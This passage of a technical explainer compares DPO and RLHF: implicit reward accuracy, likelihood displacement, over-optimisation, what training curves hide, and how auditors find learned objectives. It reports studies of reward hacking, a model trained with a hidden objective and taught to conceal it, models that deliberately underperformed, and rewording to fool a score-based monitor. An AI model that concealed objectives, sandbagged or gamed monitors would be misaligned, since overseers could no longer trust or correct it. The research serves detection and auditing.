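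The exact 50% depends on freezing the representations. In ordinary training the whole network changes, and a change that makes "yes" more likely than "no" will probably also favour "sure" over "nope", since synonyms tend to have similar weights. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that full training adds terms to their equations, but they argue that these terms don't cancel the effect, based on experiments in which they always trained every parameter.

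Razin and colleagues contrast their result with work by Im and Li, who proved that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the test answers also appeared in training. Judging familiar answers to new prompts is much easier than judging new answers, and a monitor has to do both.

### Rewording a few short answers

The first experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on the original answers and on reworded ones, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

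The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the reworded answers, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so something learned in training made the implicit reward rank the reworded pairs in the wrong order. One possible reason is the word "My", which begins both reworded chosen answers and two of the four original rejected answers, but none of the original chosen ones. Training probably made answers starting with "My" less likely, which would lower the implicit reward of the reworded chosen answers. This explanation fits the theory that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens, but it also means that different sentences might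 have given a less extreme result.

### Six models on chat and maths data

The larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning. The table shows the ranking accuracies, averaged over three training runs for each of the six models.

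| Test data | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
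| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model on the original answers, the paraphrases and both translations. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.7 points for the implicit reward and 6.5 for the explicit model, and translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more. So the table doesn't show that rewording hurts the implicit reward more. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set is itself a change of wording, because its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. If so, the implicit reward's 64.6% accuracy on the original answers already reflects the harm from rewording.

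The gap on unfamiliar data is larger for maths. After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On maths pairs from RewardBench, another benchmark, the explicit model scored 98.8%, while the implicit reward did hardly better than guessing.

On new domains, the implicit reward model matched or beat the explicit one. It did better on RewardBench's maths and code after training on chat, and on code after training on maths. When the maths-trained models ranked chat answers, neither type did better than guessing, so their similar scores there are weak evidence of how they compare. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward model sometimes does better. It scored 73.7% on RewardBench's maths after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths, which is hard to explain if the score reflects an ability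 to judge mathematics. The score may instead reflect some difference in style between the right and wrong answers in that test.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that the implicit reward matched the explicit model on familiar data but consistently did worse elsewhere. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Razin and colleagues made five passes through a small dataset, until both kinds of model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues made only one pass for the explicit model and two for DPO. More memorisation would probably make the implicit reward more dependent on the wording of its training answers. The unfamiliar data also differed. Lin and colleagues mostly tested chat, summaries and answers to questions, and the explicit model tends to do better on these in both studies.

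*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* suggests that the implicit reward may do worse because its loss applies to every token instead of only the last, or because it is measured relative to a reference model. Razin and colleagues tested similar ideas with an explicit model that averages the representations at every token and an implicit one that has no reference model. Both behaved much like the standard versions, so neither difference seems to explain the gap, although the test used only one language model.

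A third kind of reward model supports their explanation. Its reward is the probability the language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. Like the implicit reward, this comes from token probabilities, but the "Yes" token isn't part of the answer being judged. This reward model ranked the short reworded answers perfectly and scored 66.7% on the UltraFeedback paraphrases, close to the explicit model's 68.7%.

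### Is judging harder for a model that also has to write?

An older explanation for the gap is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, whereas DPO trains a single network to do both, so it might judge answers less accurately. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for this view, reporting that writing good answers is generally harder and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO loss.

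The workshop paper also attributes the problem to learning through token probabilities, because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare. This explanation is compatible with Razin and colleagues' account. The paper proposes removing the softmax, which turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. In the "yes" and "no" example, this would stop the reward of "sure" from falling, but the reward of "nope" would also stay the same, so the implicit reward still wouldn't show which answer was better.

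Razin and colleagues reply with a proof that a model can judge answers perfectly without being able to write a correct one. They assume that every answer to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. If we multiply the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. The total probability of the correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so it can stay very small if it was very small in the reference model.

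With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model generates one at most about once in 45 million. It is still useless for generating correct answers, even though its implicit reward judges them perfectly.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that a neural network can learn it. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward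 model. The DPO-trained model failed to produce a valid route for any of the 1,200 networks.

This is strong evidence that a model can rank answers without first learning to write correct ones. It doesn't show whether DPO needs a larger network to judge equally well, because the task was small and both kinds of model could fit it. Most chat answers also have no simple test of correctness. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between writing and judging may help explain why DPO-trained models often write worse answers than RLHF-trained ones, but that is a separate question from how well the implicit reward ranks answers.

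In the chat results, the implicit reward fitted nearly all the training pairs but generalized poorly to new answers. The network could therefore express the preferences in those pairs, so the cause that Gopalan and colleagues describe, a policy that can't represent the true reward, doesn't seem to explain these results either.

### Using the score as a monitor

A developer could use the implicit reward to flag bad answers by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. This check could miss a bad answer that uses words training made more likely, and it could flag a good answer for unusual phrasing. Anyone able to try several wordings could look for one that scores well without changing the content. An explicit reward model also loses accuracy on paraphrases and translations, so it shares this weakness, but it starts from a higher accuracy on chat data.

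Developers can check for the problem before relying on the score by rewording a sample of answers, confirming that the meaning is the same, and counting how often the two answers in a pair switch order. Accuracy on the original test set won't reveal the problem, as the short answers about agreement showed.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) examines implicit rewards that score the separate steps of an answer. Training fits the reward of the whole answer to a correctness label, but the reward is then used to score unfinished answers. A low score partway through may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the finished answer will be correct.

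The dependence on wording matters less if the developer only wants to know how training changed the policy's output, which is what the implicit reward measures.

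## What do DPO's training curves show, and what do they hide?

DPO's training curves show how well the policy separates preferred from rejected answers in the dataset, but not what it now writes. The loss can fall and the reward margin can grow while the policy's own answers get worse. RLHF's curves can mislead too, but they are computed from answers the policy has just written, so a developer has a better chance of noticing a problem.

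### What an engineer can watch

| Quantity | Reinforcement learning stage of RLHF | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward model's score for new answers | The implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset |
| Distance from the reference model | KL divergence, estimated from new answers | Usually missing, because estimating it takes new answers |
| Accuracy | The reward model's ranking accuracy, measured before this stage | The share of dataset pairs with a positive reward margin |
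| Outside judge | Can compare the answers that training already produces | Needs the developer to generate answers separately |

The usual DPO code also logs the loss and the log-probabilities of both answers in each pair. Holding some pairs back from training helps detect memorisation, but not problems in the answers the policy generates.

Reward hacking can raise RLHF's reward curve even when the answers don't improve. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised answers against the second model, and tracked the gold model's score. Pushing the second model's score too high could lower the gold model's score.

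A real developer has no gold model but can use an outside judge for a similar purpose. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes two runs with 1-billion-parameter models in which the reward went up, even after subtracting the KL penalty. The KL divergence reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other, and GPT-3.5 preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models' summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Both runs looked successful from the reward curve alone, but the high KL divergence was a warning sign, and GPT-3.5's preferences confirmed the problem.

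DPO's loss is also hard to interpret. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.473 for DPO and 0.037 for the paper's proposed method, which trains on a small set of filtered pairs. The paper cautions that the lower loss reflects how well the model separated the filtered labels and doesn't establish that the model generalises.

### A growing margin with both answers less likely

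The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so the margin can grow while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

In one example, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and logged the average log-probabilities. The table shows these values and the implicit rewards, calculated at β = 0.1 with the first row as the starting point.

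| Passes through the data | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | −3.3 | −7.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | −6.1 | −17.8 | 11.7 |

For a pair with these values, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.014 and then to about 0.000008, while the chosen answer becomes less likely by a factor of more than $10^{26}$. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had kept its original probability and the rejected answer's log-probability had fallen by 116.9 instead of 178.

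The size of the drop is exaggerated, because no developer would make 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. But drops are also common in ordinary runs. In the N+ study, which used a single pass through 92,858 pairs, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers generally declined.

### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the chosen answers' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

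They showed both kinds with a very small experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. They first fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
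|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Noisy labels can't explain this, and neither can conflicts between training examples, since there was only one example.

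The explanation lies in the weights $w_z$ that the model multiplies by the hidden representation to score each token $z$. To widen the gap between the two answers, training moves the representation in the direction $w_c - w_r$, the chosen token's weights minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score then changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_c - w_r)$$

If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may align with a token that has the opposite meaning.

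Suppose the first weight stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger refusal. A step of size 1 in that direction, changing only the representation, has these effects:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
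|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.75 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +0.5 | 10% | 24% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label asked, but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same kind of analysis. Let $s_c$ be the sum of the hidden representations at each position in the chosen answer, and $s_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

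$$\text{CHES} = s_c \cdot s_r - \lVert s_c \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. To test this, researchers sorted pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores always had larger drops, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that count didn't predict the drops.

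### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The same paper gives the clearest case of harm. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. The researchers ranked refusals above answers that complied and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

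DPO reduced the loss as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability from refusals in general to harmful answers.

Neither the loss nor the margins showed this. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell, but it also falls when the displacement is benign, so an engineer couldn't have told from that curve whether the displacement was harmful. Generating answers to a few dozen of the prompts would have shown whether it was.

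Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Training on a separate dataset of human-labeled answers from many models caused no displacement. The problem therefore depends heavily on the data, and the experiment that showed the drop used an unusually high share of near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has worked well.

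### Rejected answers the model would never write

Displacement also depends on how likely the rejected answer was to begin with. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely output can make even the desired answers less likely if DPO runs for too long.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1%, and a training step pushes down only the last. The usual gradient raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2%. The most likely token gains probability, while the middle two lose it along with the last. This happens often in a long pair of answers because, once they diverge, the push against each rejected token has no matching push for a chosen token at the same position.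 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links this to repetitive text, since the probability tends to collect on common words and phrases.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pattern as three effects: the probability of rejected answers drops sharply, training degrades into only suppressing those answers, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the dataset. The paper shows these effects in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appear in the preference data. The chosen answers become more likely at first, then less likely, while the two unseen answers become more likely.

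Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They show that the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger than the one for the chosen answer by a factor of $\pi(y_c)/\pi(y_r)$, which grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes rare. They contrast this with reward models, where the two gradients are equal and opposite. But they differentiate the DPO loss by probability and the reward model's loss by reward. Differentiated by the implicit reward, DPO's two gradients are also equal and opposite. The real difference has to come from how a language model's parameters translate these gradients into changes in probability, which Ren and Sutherland analyse.

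The experiments are more convincing. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, varying whether the chosen and rejected answers in each pair came from the model itself or from elsewhere. Chosen answers from elsewhere were the dataset's own solutions, and rejected answers from elsewhere came from an older, weaker model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers, and the table shows the share that got full marks, averaged over two test sets.

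| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

When the model generated both the chosen and rejected answers, the probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly and the scores were highest. When both answers came from outside sources, the smaller model became clearly worse than before training. The larger model still improved slightly, so the effect may weaken with size. Pairing a correct textbook solution with the model's own mistake, a natural approach for mathematics, produced almost no improvement.

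### Two kinds of accuracy

The accuracy curve in a DPO log shows the implicit reward's ranking accuracy. In the N+ study, this accuracy was lower than a separate reward model's at every model size and with every seed. The researchers trained both with the same learning rate, batch size and order of pairs. The separate models ranked 62.8% of the pairs correctly at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion.

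The held-out set was demanding because it covered 241 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the training set covered only 47. It therefore tested how well each reward generalized to summaries from unfamiliar systems, where the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording would hurt it. The researchers also suggest that DPO has a harder task because a reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting its last layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

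A policy can score perfectly on this measure and still be more likely to write the worse answer, because the implicit reward compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* therefore uses raw probabilities, counting a pair as correct if $\pi(y_c \mid x) \ge \pi(y_r \mid x)$. By that definition, most of the preference-trained models it tested, including some trained with RLHF, scored below 60% on common datasets.

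For comparison, the researchers used the formula for the optimal policy to calculate how that policy would score. If 80% of people prefer the chosen answer and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by about a million, enough to correct all but the most extreme misrankings. The table shows accuracy on the AlpacaFarm dataset. Since the optimum depends on β, the ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

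| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points. Length probably explains why the unadjusted figures are below 50%, because chosen answers tend to be longer and each extra token lowers an answer's probability. But the length-adjusted figures are barely better than guessing.

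The loss explains much of the shortfall. If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.47 for $c$ = 5 (a factor of about 150), but 0.007 for $c$ = 50, which is quite possible for two long answers. This helps explain why, in the researchers' own runs, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs had switched by the usual stopping point.

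They don't recommend using raw ranking accuracy to measure quality, and their results support that caution. Early in training, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, the accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling, but the win rate dropped.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

That drop looks like reward hacking, though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

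As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. When β allowed a large divergence, training often produced the best policy after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Win rates declined less for larger models and for IPO. In such a run, a developer who waits several passes for signs of memorisation would stop much too late.

A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fitted these win rates well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

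$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall but not this exact shape.

DPO's own metrics didn't show where the win rate peaked. Across the DPO and SLiC runs, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

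Rafailov and colleagues say the problem arises because many policies fit the pairs equally well, including some that put most of their probability on answers outside the dataset. To test whether this happens only in language models, they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that weren't in the data. Unlike DPO, RLHF would score such answers when the policy generated them, though the score might be wrong.

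### Is a falling chosen reward a bad sign?

Rafailov and colleagues also argue that developers should partly expect the chosen reward to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble its typical output, and their average implicit reward has to become negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, the win rate at first improved while the chosen reward fell, but the win rate later declined.

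*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared 16 DPO set-ups for a customer-service agent. The sign of the chosen reward best predicted which ones worked. Set-ups that kept it positive improved the agent, while those where it turned negative made the model forget skills, even though their margins were larger.

The two findings are compatible because Tang's chosen answers were actions from the agent's successful attempts, not its typical output. They were paired with actions from its failures, and a policy that learns to succeed more often should make the successful actions more likely. The chosen reward may therefore be a useful warning when the chosen answers are the best of the model's own, and much less useful after fine-tuning on the chosen answers. However, sixteen set-ups on one benchmark are thin evidence for a general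 rule.

Displacement also occurs in models that take images as well as text. In *ACPO* (2026), DPO's chosen reward for such models rose briefly and then fell markedly after step 1,000. The paper's remedy shifts most of the optimisation pressure onto the rejected answer and keeps the chosen reward steady. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence in the objective.

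A steadier training curve doesn't necessarily mean a better model. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), removing the push against rejected answers early in training lowered DPO's win rate. That push may be part of why DPO generalises better than fine-tuning on good answers alone, so a remedy that weakens it too much could lose some of that benefit.

### Measuring what the policy writes

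Collecting the missing information takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning. A developer can pause training at regular intervals, have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts, and save the answers. The developer can then use them to estimate the KL divergence, and an outside judge can compare them with the starting model's answers. Reading twenty of them would reveal an obvious failure, such as summaries without spaces.

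The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. With 500 prompts, the number used in the ranking study, sampling error is about 2 points on a win rate near 50% and about 3 points on the difference between two independent samples, so a 5-point decline between saved versions could be chance. The prompts also have to cover more than the main task, because a developer who had checked only ordinary requests would have missed the collapse in refusals.

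A separately trained reward model can score far more answers than a human judge can. In the N+ study, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored individual summaries by smaller policies. In one post, the writer's mother woke him with a loud television, he retaliated by blasting "Gangnam Style", and she shut off the internet. The DPO policy's summary said she was annoyed by the song "on the morning TV wake-up call", a mistake that the policy's loss on old pairs could not have revealed. The reward model gave this summary −0.68, compared with 1.34 for the human-written summary and −3.99 for the fine-tuned model's.

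A reward model used this way only measures the policy, so training doesn't push the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. Some pressure remains if the developer saves many versions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, but it is much weaker than in reinforcement learning. The reward model can still be inaccurate. In the N+ study, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 77% for the largest. A reward model trained on the same labels as the policy will also learn those labels' biases, such as a preference for long answers. Training it on fresh labels from different annotators would make it a better check.

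Developers who use online DPO get much of this information as a by-product. With either version of DPO, these checks cover only the prompts and qualities the developer thought to measure, so finding behaviors that nobody anticipated requires an audit of the finished model.

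## How can an auditor find out what the model learned, and would a reward model help?

A reward model would help an auditor find out what the training rewarded, but not what the policy learned. An auditor investigates what a trained model has come to favour, including traits its developers never intended. After DPO, the auditor still has the preference pairs, the reference model and the finished policy, which are enough for most of the available methods. But DPO produces no separate reward model that an auditor could easily check for biases before anyone trains the policy.

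### What a reward model makes possible

An explicit reward model can score any text, including text the policy would never generate, so an auditor can change one trait of an answer and see whether the score changes. Developers can test the reward model on benchmarks before they use it. If it is biased, they can correct the labels and retrain it, or subtract a penalty from its scores. They can also keep it after training to monitor the policy's answers.

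An auditor can also easily search a reward model for biases that nobody suspected. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, mention work by Christian and colleagues, who went through a reward model's whole vocabulary to find the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

Chen and colleagues go further with Obj-Disco, a program that turns a reward signal into a short list of objectives in plain English. Each objective $r_n$ scores an answer from 0 to 1 on one described trait. In its simplest form, the program looks for a few objectives and weights such that

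$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{k} w_n\, r_n(x,y)$$

The program works from checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved during reinforcement learning. In each round, it samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which its current list of traits predicts the reward worst. A language model reads the successive checkpoints' answers to these prompts and proposes traits that seem to be increasing. The program picks the proposed trait that most reduces the prediction error, and adds it to the list only if other language models score it consistently and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

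In one case study, Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with GRPO on an open reward model that was meant to reward helpfulness. A representative run of Obj-Disco found three objectives:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| More specific and clearer practical advice | 0.35 |
| Longer and more verbose answers | 0.27 |
| More permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The developers of a helpfulness model presumably wanted only the first of these, but a single run can easily miss such problems. Obj-Disco reported a misaligned objective in 59% of 34 runs. Checking against a list of 15 objectives written in advance found a misaligned objective in 44% of runs, and asking a language model for a list never found one.

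The saved checkpoints seem to help. The program found the misaligned behaviour in three of four trials when it had them, but in one of four when it had only the first and last versions of the policy.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the lists were complete. They trained new policies on the discovered objectives and divided their average true reward by that of policies trained on the true reward. This ratio was above 90% in every setting, but it may overstate how complete the lists were, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the untrained policy scores 8 and one trained on the true reward scores 10, a policy that learned nothing would get 80%.

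Obj-Disco did less well in a test with people. Participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the answer from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the best alternative method, 21% for the untrained model and 25% expected by chance.

Obj-Disco needs an explicit reward signal, and its main experiments used PPO and GRPO, not DPO. An auditor could try using it on the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, but that reward depends so much on exact wording that a list of general traits might explain it poorly.

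### Why the reward model is not enough

A reward model is also a large neural network, and it outputs a score without giving reasons. Some researchers have tried to make it easier to interpret with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from such features. The researchers had GPT-4o label each feature based on the texts that activated it. Among the features that correlated positively with human preference, one responded to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and responsible communication.

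*SparseRM* (2025) takes a similar approach. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, four of its ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct. One of the ten had the label "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". These examples are encouraging, but they don't measure how often an auditor would find an unknown bias this way. A feature's label also describes the texts that activate it, which may not explain why the feature affects the score.

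The more serious problem is that a reward model shows only what training rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned. Training may have ended early or gone badly. The policy may have found answers that the reward model overrates, or a later stage of training may have changed its behaviour. It may also have learned a different goal that earned the same reward. For example, a policy that tries to be helpful and one that tries to get a high score from the reward model could do equally well on every training prompt.

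An auditor therefore has to examine the finished policy whether it was trained with RLHF or DPO. A reward model is most useful earlier, for testing the labels, and a DPO developer can get much of that benefit by training one on the same preference pairs. Because this model wasn't used to train the policy, it is weaker evidence about the policy than RLHF's reward model would be, but it can reveal a bias in the labels just as well.

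### What a blind audit found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a goal of this kind. They taught a model 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly, and trained it to write responses that fit those claims. One claim was that recipes get higher ratings if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), further training then taught the model to conceal these biases.

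Separate teams had to discover the objective themselves. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it partly by looking at sparse-autoencoder features. But Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

A blind audit can therefore uncover a hidden objective by studying the policy, though an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is no hidden objective. The objective in this case was planted deliberately, and an accidental one might be weaker or less coherent. In another contest that Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and they classified one model in five correctly.

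### Reading the preference data

For a DPO-trained model, the obvious place to start is the preference data, since the pairs are the whole training signal. An auditor measures a set of traits in both answers of each pair, such as length, number of lists, or agreement with the user's opinion. Counting how often the chosen answer has more of each trait gives a first impression. But traits often occur together, so it is better to fit them all at once:

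$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big[f_j(x,y_1) - f_j(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $f_j$ measures trait $j$, and $w_j$ shows how strongly the labels favour it when the other traits are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward function that has few enough terms for a person to read. An auditor can hold back some pairs and check how many of their labels the model predicts. If it predicts 62% and a full reward model predicts 75%, the list of traits leaves out something that the full model learned.

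The method finds only traits that someone thought to measure. A language model can suggest more, and Chen and colleagues mention VibeCheck, a program that looks for qualitative differences to explain pairwise preferences. The auditor also can't tell from a weight whether a preference is mistaken. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, so the auditor needs a measure of quality or a sample of pairs that experts consider equally good.

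The analysis doesn't involve a policy, so it works the same way for DPO and RLHF but doesn't directly show what either policy learned. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tries to connect preference data to what a model learns from it. It trains an adapter, a small add-on network, to adjust a model's sparse features using the UltraFeedback pairs, so that researchers can see which features the training strengthens or weakens. However, it uses SimPO rather than DPO, and an adapter restricted to these features may not learn what ordinary training would.

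### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a policy's behavior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained with PPO to be less toxic. They knew the true reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with it.

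They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before training. They then froze a language model and trained one linear layer on top of it to give the non-toxic output in each pair the higher reward. The loss was the toxic output's reward minus the non-toxic one's, doubled whenever the toxic output scored higher.

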